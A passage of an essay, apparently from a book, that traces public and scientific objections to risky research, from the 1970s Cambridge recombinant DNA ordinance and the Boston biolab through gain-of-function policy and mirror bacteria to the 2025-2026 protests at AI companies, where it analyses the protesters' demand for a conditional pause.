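The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. Residents packed the chamber, and high school students sang "This Land Is Your Land". In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a film of the proceedings, Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning scientific abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

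The councillors wanted to know if there was zero risk, and the scientists answered with probabilities. Vellucci asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town. *David Clem* (Scheffler, 2023) records that Clem, a young councillor who had studied urban planning at MIT, asked whether it wasn't common sense to choose somewhere with fewer people. When a Harvard biochemist assured them that the work was safe, Vellucci recalled waking as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River.

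Residents outside City Hall objected to imposed risk with signs that read "No Recombination Without Representation". Vellucci made the same complaint when he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, where the dean lived. The dean said he would sympathise with the mayor.

Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, had tried to calm people by saying that Cambridge was no special case. Visitors came to Harvard from everywhere, he told the *Phoenix*, so if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". This was a terrible way to reassure people, and it also raised a problem for the councillors. If Branton was right, Cambridge could not accept the danger on everyone else's behalf, and moving the laboratory to the desert would not necessarily contain it.

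On 7 July, after a second hearing, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), published that autumn, complained that less restricted experiments were continuing at both universities, whereas some later accounts describe a ban on all recombinant DNA work. The group feared that the continuing experiments might be just as dangerous because they had almost no physical barriers around them. Itself a party to the dispute, the group also alleged that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

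The council extended the moratorium by three months. In January 1977 Vellucci asked for 90 more days and got 30, so the halt lasted seven months. It had little effect on Harvard and was easier for the university to accept because its P3 laboratories would not be finished until early June. MIT had P3 laboratories ready from late December.

### Nine citizens, then eight

The council also wanted a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents to serve on it. He gave his reasons in the letter announcing its members on 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would spend its time fighting over the neutral ones. He also decided against a board of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views.

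The board's members included a nun who served as secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University sociologist aligned with Science for the People. Later accounts put the size of the board at seven, eight or nine. Sullivan's list was numbered to nine, with the city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, as chairman. By January the vice-chairman, Daniel Hayes, was presiding, the city had an acting health commissioner, and Dalton counted eight members in *DNA, Eventually*. Most likely, Comunale had left the board and nobody had replaced him.

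Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". The members met twice a week for about four months. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They worked much like a jury and wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt that the research was safe for the city. Meanwhile, supporters and opponents of the research set up rival booths at a market in Kendall Square, and scientists showed city representatives around their laboratories.

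The board unanimously found that the work could go ahead under certain conditions. The council adopted most of these in its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). All experiments had to follow the NIH guidelines, and those in P3 laboratories also had to use microbes at the EK2 level or better. Hayes explained that some experiments then confined to P4 might be downgraded to P3, in which case the weakened bacteria would provide a second barrier "at not much trouble to the researcher". Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had argued against germ weapons, supported recombinant DNA research. His only reservation about the report was that this rule was stricter than necessary, because such precautions would have been safe enough for P4 experiments.

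The rules also required institutions to write a safety manual, train their staff and investigate any unusual illness among them. Institutions had to test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect escaped bacteria in workers' intestines. Each institution's own biohazards committee had to include a technician and at least one outsider approved by the city. Laboratories at P2 and P3 had to be free of rodents and insects, a requirement that covered the ants at Harvard.

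The city banned experiments that NIH considered too dangerous for P3 and EK2 containment together. It also created a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to inspect laboratories and review every proposal. If NIH later relaxed its rules for an experiment, the committee had to approve the change before it took effect in Cambridge. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, which Harvard could easily have afforded, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

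On 7 February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. He then voted for the ordinance, which passed 9–0, and filed an affidavit stating that he still opposed it. Ackermann, who had steered the proposals through the council, thought a ban would be futile. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes her prediction that scientists barred from their laboratories would work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

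### Why they agreed

The council had divided almost evenly in July but voted unanimously in February. One explanation is that the councillors could rely on a board that was also unanimous, even though one of its members was close to the research's fiercest critics. Even Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board for educating itself and for its sober judgement.

Part of the explanation is that the evidence favoured the research and its supporters presented their case better. The choice of members also helped. The board wrote in its report that it had never worried about the universities losing money or researchers, as a panel of scientists might have. The conditions also made it easier for doubters to approve the research. Someone who is 80 per cent convinced that a laboratory is safe can ask for weaker bacteria and a community inspector, then approve the research with a better conscience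 than if the only choice were whether to ban it.

The conditions also partly addressed the pickets' slogan by giving residents seats on the committees that monitored the laboratories. This gave residents much more say than a notice in the classified ads, though it did not amount to consent from 100,000 people.

All this depended on the question being about safety, because no containment level would satisfy someone who thinks scientists should not create new forms of life.

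### What the board did not decide

Some opponents in Cambridge objected to the research on moral grounds. The biochemist Walter Gilbert, who supported the research, remembers opponents who thought that moving genes between species violated "God's law in some deep sense". In an editorial, the *Crimson* described biohazards as a lesser danger than the power to intervene in evolution, and regretted that Harvard had never debated the ethics. It called for a national debate and, in the meantime, for all the research to be moved for several years to a single site such as Fort Detrick.

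The review board wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were "beyond the scope of our charge". Sullivan had asked only about public health, just as the Asilomar organisers had asked only about biohazards. Berg had discussed wider questions with Leon Kass over dinner in 1970, including whether scientists would eventually use such techniques to alter human beings. The two men corresponded afterwards, and Kass soon published a widely read article on the social consequences of the new biology.

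Another issue was who would own the results. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* reported in 1977 that molecular biologists were giving briefings on Wall Street, that General Electric held three patents in the field, and that Stanford and the University of California had applied for patents. Containment would not settle this issue, since even a perfectly sealed laboratory can produce a drug that few patients can afford. Critics also questioned the promised benefits. In testimony printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), they argued that cleaning up carcinogens would do more against cancer than splicing genes.

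The focus on accidents left out even some of the risks. The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA under Gilbert, says the debate ignored bioterrorism, the deliberate release of a dangerous organism.

Critics of the Asilomar approach think it suited the scientists. Scheffler cites the political scientist Herbert Gottweis, who argued that a system of graded risks let people dispute the details of safety while molecular biologists kept control of the rules. Winner's fear that talk of escapes would crowd out larger questions fits Asilomar well, but it fits Cambridge less well because residents there used arguments about risk to take some control from the biologists. Massachusetts law let towns act against dangers to public health, so once Vellucci had described the laboratory as such a danger, the city had the authority to stop it. The council would have had no comparable power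 if he had complained about the meaning of human evolution instead.

The defence of the narrow question is that it made agreement possible, and I think the voting record supports this. The board could decide whether MIT needed weaker bacteria without first settling what genetic engineering would do to humanity. A city council is also a strange body to decide whether people may redesign life, particularly if neighbouring Belmont can decide differently.

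But this defence works only if somebody else takes up the larger questions in time. Science for the People had called for a national moratorium on splicing together genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally, until the public had a way to decide, scientists had reassessed the dangers, and safer methods were available. The group wanted this done before "intellectual and economic investment" in the technology grew. *Splicing Life* (1982), a report by a presidential commission, did examine genetic engineering with human beings, but by the time the commission reported to the Senate in November 1982, companies were already building factories for gene-spliced bacteria. The commission could still influence what scientists did to people, but it was too late for a debate about whether to develop the technique at all.

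### Dissent without departures

The best-known scientific opponents had no gene-splicing work of their own to give up. Wald and Hubbard studied vision, and Williams studied insects. Richard Lewontin, another Harvard biologist who had opposed the research or urged caution, worked on the genetics of evolution. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology department at the California Institute of Technology, was closer to the field and was the most prominent dissenter from outside Cambridge. He warned that bacteria might acquire dangerous abilities from the genes of higher organisms.

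Their objections were a kind of employee defection, and without them the *Phoenix* might have had no story. But Williams threatened only to change offices. The researchers whose own experiments were at stake had stopped some of them in 1974, then resumed once they had rules they could accept. One would expect this of people who object to risk, and it makes their dissent quite different from that of Donald Barnes, who left primate research and then campaigned against it.

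### After the fears faded

Friction with the city led Harvard to advocate federal control. In March 1978 a House committee approved a bill that would have barred states and towns from setting their own standards for gene splicing, according to *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research* (1978). Congress never passed such a law. Berkeley, Princeton, Amherst and other towns followed Cambridge in adopting rules, as did the states of Maryland and New York.

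Estimates of the danger kept falling as scientists learned that the strains of *E. coli* used in laboratories survived poorly outside them, and that bacteria exchange genes in nature all the time. NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. By 1981 Mark Ptashne, the Harvard biologist behind the P3 laboratory, was telling officials in neighbouring Somerville that they were legislating against a purely hypothetical hazard. No public health crisis has been traced to the technique since.

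Many people expected the strict ordinance to drive researchers away, but in October 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen announced plans for a laboratory in East Cambridge. At a hearing that lasted three hours, according to McKibben's *City Hears Debate on Biogen Plans* (1980), some residents objected to "biological pollution", and Gilbert assured them the laboratory would be safe. In 1981 the council voted 8 to 1 to extend its rules to private companies. Vellucci cast the only vote against, saying that DNA work did not belong in a city of 100,000 people. The council also made the companies share the cost of enforcement, which revived, in a small way, the question of who profits.

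The rules were tested on 4 June 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company was negotiating at the time to grow such bacteria on a much larger scale, and its president took water samples from the sewer drains afterwards. Biogen stayed, and Vellucci reportedly said at a ribbon-cutting that he had no fear of recombinant DNA "as long as it paid taxes".

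Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the ordinance helped anchor the biotechnology industry in Cambridge. Scheffler agrees, explaining that a company in Cambridge could show lenders a permit, whereas a company in a town without rules never knew when the neighbours might organise. This is plausible, but companies also wanted to be within walking distance of MIT and Harvard. A town with the same rules and no universities would hardly have attracted the 130 biotechnology firms that now hold permits in Cambridge.

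The residents' own views, then or later, are harder to establish. Crowded hearings show only that many people attended, and Leber argues that the episode became a legend of public participation partly because historians at MIT recorded it so thoroughly. In the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023), city officials claim that residents "feel protected by the process", but this is an opinion about their own work. Their better evidence is that people now complain about noise, light, parking and the loss of housing.

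A few years after asking why the research had to be in a crowded city, David Clem became a developer and filled old factories in East Cambridge with biotechnology companies. In November 1998 he wanted to build a huge laboratory complex on the site of a former gasworks. Far more people spoke against the complex than for it at the planning board's hearing, and the opponents wanted a park instead.

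## Dangerous pathogens and mirror life

Cambridge argued about gene splicing for eight months and then let it proceed. Across the Charles River, Boston residents delayed a laboratory for deadly germs such as Ebola for most of a decade. They had an advantage over the critics in Cambridge because Ebola had already killed people, while spliced bacteria might turn out to be harmless.

### The laboratory on Albany Street

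Boston University had planned the laboratory since 2003, when it received $120 million from NIH's infectious disease institute, as Katsnelson reported in *NIH to re-review Boston biolab* (2008). The plans included rooms at BSL-4, the strictest containment level, for germs such as Ebola that had no vaccine or treatment. The university chose a site on its medical campus in the South End, a crowded district next to Roxbury, one of the city's poorer areas, which has a large Black population.

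Residents of both districts feared an accident or a terrorist attack, according to The Boston Globe's *BU Lab will Begin Studying Deadly Viruses* (2017). Many also thought it unfair that the government and the university had chosen their neighbourhood rather than a wealthy suburb. Perfect containment would have ended the fear of an accident but not the complaint about fairness. Moving the laboratory to a wealthy suburb would have ended that complaint, even if the germs were just as likely to escape there. The complaint also goes further than an objection to imposed risk. A wealthy neighbour of the laboratory could object that nobody had asked him, but he could hardly say that officials routinely put unwanted buildings near people like him.

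In 2004 three of the university's researchers caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, while working with what they believed was a harmless strain. The public did not find out until January 2005. Opponents of the new building now had an accident to cite. The infections were poor evidence about how well the building would contain Ebola, because tularemia does not pass from person to person and the researchers were not working in anything like a BSL-4 room. The delay was more relevant to how promptly the university would tell its neighbours if something went wrong.

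Mayor Thomas Menino and the construction unions supported the laboratory, which was expected to create jobs. David Ozonoff, a professor of environmental health at the university, first supported it and later opposed it, but there were no mass resignations.

The residents had the most success in court. In 2006 a Massachusetts judge, Ralph Gants, ruled that the state had acted arbitrarily when it approved the university's environmental report. The report's worst case was a release of anthrax, which does not spread between people, and the university had not properly considered other sites. The state's highest court upheld the ruling in December 2007. Neither court stopped the construction. In a separate federal case, a court raised safety concerns that NIH tried to address with a further study, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Research Council Report slams NIH findings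 on Boston U containment lab*.

NIH concluded in July 2007 that Boston was the safest of three possible sites, as Grens reported in *NIH botched biolab safety study*. The other two were in a small Massachusetts town and in rural New Hampshire, so the result would surprise anyone who expects epidemics to spread faster in cities. Massachusetts asked the National Research Council, which advises American governments on science, to check the draft study. The Council's committee replied that November that the draft was "not sound and credible".

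The committee's main objection in the National Research Council's *Technical Input on the National Institutes of Health's Draft Supplementary Risk Assessments* (2007) was that NIH had studied the wrong germs. If a germ rarely passes from one person to another, the number of people living nearby makes little difference. The committee wanted NIH to include germs that spread easily and to use a model that properly accounted for population density. It praised NIH for choosing the germs together with the community, but the consultation seems to have made the study worse, because the diseases that frighten people most are not always the ones that would spread fastest through a city.

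The committee found fault with the study but, according to *Biolab Draft Deemed Weak* (2007), did not comment on whether the South End was a suitable place for the laboratory.

In March 2008 NIH's director still called the risks "extremely low", but NIH appointed an outside panel to advise on a new assessment. Its members included experts in environmental justice, which concerns how much pollution and other dangers fall on poor and minority communities. The panel therefore considered the fairness objection, but this had less legal force than the accident objection because a 1994 presidential order required federal agencies to consider such communities without giving anyone a new right to sue.

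The National Research Council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2010) found the plans for the new assessment and its choice of pathogens appropriate. NIH published the final assessment in July 2012. It covered 13 pathogens, including the SARS virus and the 1918 influenza virus, and NIH judged the danger to the public very low at all three sites. A federal judge accepted the assessment the following year.

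This was a serious answer to people who feared an accident, but it did little to answer those who objected to the choice of neighbourhood. It may have helped their case, because if all three sites were safe, safety could not be the reason for choosing the one beside Roxbury. The university's reason was that its hospital and medical researchers were already there.

The laboratory got permission for BSL-2 work in March 2012 and for BSL-4 work on 6 December 2017, and its first Ebola samples arrived in August 2018, according to When and Where in Boston's *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories is built*. A reprinted news report, Boston University's *Research On the World's Deadliest Microbes will soon begin*, mentions more than 50 permits and approvals and "failed lawsuits". The lawsuits did not close the laboratory, but the $200 million building stood mostly empty for years after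 its completion in 2008, and NIH had to redo a study it had been ready to rely on. The government had committed its money three years before the first ruling, so the residents were left arguing about how to use a building that already existed.

### Viruses made worse on purpose

All 13 pathogens in the Boston study existed outside the laboratory. In 2022 scientists in the same building, working at BSL-3, gave the original Covid-19 virus the spike protein of the milder Omicron variant. The new virus killed 80 per cent of infected mice. Newspapers reported that the scientists had created a deadlier virus, because Omicron alone killed none of the mice, but the university replied that the new virus was less deadly than the original, which killed them all.

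Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe a new ability, and most of them are uncontroversial. The dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen more deadly or more contagious. Scientists who do them hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines.

The dispute began in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Journalists reported the work first, and only "a tiny number of scientists" took up the criticism, according to *Headwinds and harm* by Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who is one of those critics and so not a neutral source. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work. The pause lasted a year, and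 they resumed once they thought they had explained them.

Accidents at federal laboratories outside gain-of-function research led to the next pause. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. It then admitted that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. These incidents made it harder to claim that the best American laboratories did not make careless mistakes, and in July a group of scientists called for a halt to the creation of new pandemic viruses until the risk had been measured.

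Two scientists who sided with that group, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, had tried to estimate the risk. American BSL-3 laboratories had recorded four infections in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years of work with dangerous germs, or about a 0.2 per cent chance per laboratory each year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this by the chance that an infected worker would start an epidemic, and then by the number of people a flu pandemic might kill. The result was an expected toll of about 2,000 to more than a million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, objected that average laboratories were a poor guide to his own, which had extra barriers and vaccinated staff. He calculated that an outbreak would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

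That is more than twice the age of the universe, and the chance that he had overlooked something is surely far greater than the risk he calculated. But his objection to using average laboratories was reasonable, and the upper end of the critics' range depended on an engineered virus staying as lethal as H5N1 had been in known human cases. Experts disagreed too widely for more data on laboratory accidents to settle the question soon.

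On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The order affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and set up a panel in the health department to review risky proposals. Critics had asked for a measurement of the risk and for strict limits, but they got a long consultants' report and the panel. According to Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged.

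### The effect of Covid-19

In 2020 many people began to suspect that the Covid-19 virus had escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that studied related viruses and had received NIH money. The evidence remains inconclusive. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* notes that America's National Intelligence Council thought a natural origin more likely, with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin, also with low confidence. In a 2023 YouGov poll, about two-thirds of Americans said the virus had probably come from a Chinese laboratory.

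A possible leak thus helped the critics more than the confirmed accidents of 2014. But policy changed more slowly than public opinion. Wain-Hobson complains that little changed in the United States until 2024, when the Biden administration issued new rules that he considered weak. Those rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace them. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and that summer NIH halted dozens of projects, some on tuberculosis.

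A change of government explains the timing better than any new argument does. Jay Bhattacharya, Trump's choice to run NIH, was a prominent supporter of the laboratory-leak theory and said he wanted to make sure "a Wuhan situation never happens again". His other measures also affected research unrelated to viruses. The Economist found that NIH awarded 38 per cent fewer grants with foreign partners per year in 2025 and 2026 than in the previous three years. One project NIH suspended, which posed no pandemic risk, was an Italian engineer's study of a microscopic plate for delivering drugs into arthritic joints.

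The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, and they took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible, harder to treat or able to infect new hosts, if the result could seriously damage society. If such an outcome is possible but not likely, scientists can get funding after a single review body has examined the proposal. Scientists whose experiment unexpectedly falls into the prohibited category must stop and report it within 24 hours. An institution that fails to do so can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

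This is the strictest rule that critics of the research have won. Its opening paragraph sounds categorical, saying that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but the stated reason is that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Reviewers are also told in a footnote to weigh the value of new medicines against the danger. The policy calls the review body independent, but the funding agencies set it up and its members include officials. Reason had pointed out that only Congress could move oversight outside the department that pays for the research. Congress would also have to act before the prohibition could cover privately funded laboratories.

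By late November 2026 the new system was still not working. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue detailed guidance. Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers, in a list of regulatory changes called *Immediate*, to watch for that guidance and that the projects NIH had flagged remained paused. The suspension of May 2025, which began as a stopgap, had in practice been the rule for eighteen months. NIH had also proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines, which date from the Cambridge dispute, with rules for all hazardous biological research, but the proposal was still a draft.

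Many microbiologists dislike the new policy. Their professional society, the ASM, warned that it would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said the country should invest in facilities and training so that scientists could do the work safely. That fully answers an ordinary objection about risk, but it does not satisfy Wain-Hobson, who wholeheartedly supports research on natural Ebola even though laboratory workers have died in accidents with such viruses. He objects to the engineered ones because an accident could kill people everywhere, and he challenges defenders of the research to name one vaccine, drug or test it has produced. Some critics might change their minds if defenders could name several.

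### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody knew how to make. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

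Immune systems detect bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and enzymes cut up bacterial proteins by fitting around them. Neither works well on mirror-image molecules, just as a right hand does not fit a left glove. A mirror bacterium might therefore grow in a person without provoking much of an immune response. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and the microbes that eat ordinary bacteria would struggle to digest it. It would have trouble using most natural food too, but some nutrients are the same in both forms, and the scientists thought these might be enough. In the worst case, it would spread through soil and oceans and kill people, animals and crops on several continents.

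The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. The recommendation covered bacteria with built-in safeguards, such as dependence on a chemical found only in the laboratory, because a safeguard could fail and somebody else could remove it. Their objection was still about risk, but they had decided in advance that no level of containment would count as proof of safety.

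The signers included several people who might have been expected to defend the research. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up after studying the danger. George Church, who had worked on gene splicing at Harvard, also signed, as did the geneticist Craig Venter, whose institute had built a bacterium with a synthetic genome. Adamala's decision was an unusual employee defection, because she abandoned research she had chosen herself and nobody had picketed her laboratory. She could still continue her career by building artificial cells out of ordinary molecules.

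In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the warning, and UNESCO's bioethics committee issued a non-binding recommendation for a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. A footnote to the American government's policy of July 2026 lists the "creation of mirror organisms" among the forms of dangerous research that it will not fund. This ban on federal funding came nineteen months after the warning, whereas critics of engineered flu viruses had waited nearly fifteen years for theirs.

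This speed was partly luck, because the government was already writing a policy on dangerous biology and officials needed to add only a footnote. The new policy also suited mirror life because it is based on what research might cause. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules had applied to a list of regulated pathogens. Such a list is unlikely to include an organism that does not exist. The footnote was probably connected with the scientists' warning, since hardly anyone else had been discussing the subject.

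### Why some scientists stopped

Warnings from inside a profession do not always succeed where protests from outside fail. In Boston, the neighbours won years of delay and a better study, but the BSL-4 research went ahead. The leading critics in the virus dispute were scientists, yet for more than a decade they won little except a temporary pause and a weak review panel. Politicians imposed the strict rule after a pandemic, over the protests of the microbiologists' own society.

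The two groups of scientists differed in what they had to lose. Lipsitch is an epidemiologist and Wain-Hobson was known for his work on HIV, so neither was asking to end his own experiments. The same had been true of the leading opponents of gene splicing in Cambridge. Fouchier was defending his own work, which he wanted to continue. The mirror-life warning came partly from the people best able to build the organism, and once they had refused, hardly anyone was left to defend building it. They also spoke when a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, before a laboratory's budget or a company's share price could depend on it. The biologists who met at Asilomar had also stopped work early, but they expected valuable results soon and started again within a year.

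The benefits were also smaller. Mirror-image molecules might make good drugs because the body is slow to break them down, but chemists can already make many of them without a living mirror cell. The signers proposed to let that chemistry continue. They were giving up a scientific ambition and perhaps a cheap way to manufacture drugs to avoid a danger to most life on earth, and that trade is easy to accept even for someone who thinks the danger is unlikely.

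Scientists disagree more about the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror version would let drug makers produce long mirror proteins that are very difficult to make by chemistry alone. It would also be one of the largest steps towards a mirror bacterium. Some researchers want to stop before anyone builds one, while others, including some who are trying to build it, think the work is safe to continue as long as nobody puts a mirror ribosome in a cell.

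## What protesters at AI companies object to

Unlike the scientists who gave up on mirror bacteria, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has shareholders. It raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*. On the first day of trading, protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters asked for a ban on letting AI systems build their own successors. Like many neighbours of the Boston laboratory, they mainly fear an accident, but one that could kill everyone. Other protesters object to things the companies do deliberately, such as supplying the military, and no safeguard would satisfy them.

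### Who has protested

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 to demand a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems. The group keeps its protests within the law. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that, by PauseAI's account, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not allow illegal protests. A separate group, Stop the AI Race, organised the San Francisco marches of 2026 under Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher. People from climate campaigns, civil rights organisations and trade unions founded Irreplaceable in August 2026, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

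Stop AI became known for blocking the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. At a protest in February 2025, it demanded that the company shut down and that the government permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at nearly all mental work. Police arrested three people for trespassing, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* reports that some of the crowd had come instead to call for an investigation into the death of Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide.

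In September 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. Trazzi began his own on 5 September outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet came from Amsterdam to join him on the third day. Waite (2025) reported in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* that several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices had stopped to talk, but that many more looked at the floor as they walked past.

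Trazzi then turned to marches. On 21 March 2026, his supporters walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and to Elon Musk's company xAI, warning about systems that could automate research and improve themselves, according to Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026). A larger crowd marched to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on 11 July. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, photographed a banner outside OpenAI that read "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE". The Financial Express (2026) reported that Trazzi led chants full of expletives against the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. People filmed from restaurants and balconies, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

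The march on 17 September fell on the last day of Dreamforce, a technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). This time the marchers continued to City Hall and asked the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency. They also called on OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*.

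On 20 October Irreplaceable organised "Freeze AI Now" rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, people protested on both coasts. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reported that some demonstrators in San Francisco demanded a ban on self-improving AI, and that police arrested others, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, reported that protesters in New York tried to block the entrance to the Nasdaq building in Times Square. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) found that the worries in San Francisco ranged from a stock market bubble to models their makers cannot control.

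| Protest | Reported turnout | Reported arrests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Golden Gate Xpress: about 35 | 3 |
| San Francisco, 21 March 2026 | Trazzi: nearly 200; Republic World: dozens | None |
| San Francisco, 11 July 2026 | Financial Express: about 400; Hindustan Times: over 200; Hunter: hundreds | None |
| San Francisco, 17 September 2026 | Africanews: dozens; Torrez: about two dozen | None |
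| San Francisco, 20 October 2026 | KQED: about two dozen | None |
| San Francisco, 19 November 2026 | KQED and Pho: over 100; UA.News: about three dozen by 11 a.m. | About 4 |
| New York, 19 November 2026 | UA.News: about 30 | At least 4 |

Some of these counts differ because people come and go. The low figure for San Francisco in November is for the morning, and Pho noted that the crowd had thinned by the afternoon. The fall in turnout after July doesn't necessarily mean that support was fading, since the marches in March and July were on Saturdays and the later protests were on working days.

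The crowds at these marches were all small. In London, more than 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026. In a press release, PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. At Livermore in June 1982, police arrested more than twice as many people as attended any of these marches, even by the highest estimate.

### A pause if everyone pauses

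Trazzi's hunger strike called on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models, the most capable of their time, if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did so too. In 2026 Stop the AI Race put the same demand to the chief executive of every major laboratory and added the condition that the others "credibly" pause. A company could make this promise and keep working the next day. Trazzi told Waite that many people had misunderstood this. He chose the demand because he thought that it would make the world better and that Hassabis might agree to it within a couple of weeks.

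This *conditional pause* suits a risk objection because the danger depends on what all the companies do. Suppose, using invented figures, that five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance per year of building a system that kills everyone. The combined chance is about 9.6 per cent. If one company stops, the chance falls to about 7.8 per cent, and it may not fall at all if that company's staff and customers move to a rival. If all five stop, it falls to zero. Someone who cares only about the danger can therefore reasonably let each company wait for the others.

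Someone who thinks an experiment is wrong in itself can't accept a promise to stop it only once every other laboratory has stopped. The people who picketed the American Museum of Natural History in 1976, for example, would not have asked Lester Aronson to promise to stop operating on cats on those terms.

The group's other proposals are also about risk. The Hindustan Times reported that people could keep using existing AI systems during a pause, while researchers would move to narrower applications and to making AI safe. In September the organisers said the pause should last until stronger safeguards and international rules were in place. When Transformer described the groups as anti-AI, PauseAI's supporters complained that they opposed only AGI and that most of them considered themselves techno-optimists.

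A chief executive can promise a conditional pause without changing anything. Some people who shared the hunger strikers' fears pointed out this weakness at the time. They thought the companies would never all stop unless governments made them, so Trazzi should have asked Hassabis to lobby for a mandatory halt. Others thought the best thing about the demand was how little it required, because a company might agree and its agreement would be news.

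The second view seems right about the first step, because if every chief executive had made the promise, none of them could go on saying that the others would refuse. Most of the remaining difficulty is in making the promise credible, since somebody would have to check that no company was secretly training a new model in a data centre on another continent. The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 managed without inspectors, but they were a small profession, had little money at stake and expected to resume soon.

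Hassabis has come closest to agreeing. When a Bloomberg journalist asked him in January 2026 about a collective pause, he answered, "I think so," according to a July report in the Financial Express. The newspaper also reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had responded directly to the group's demand.

### Gambling with other people's lives

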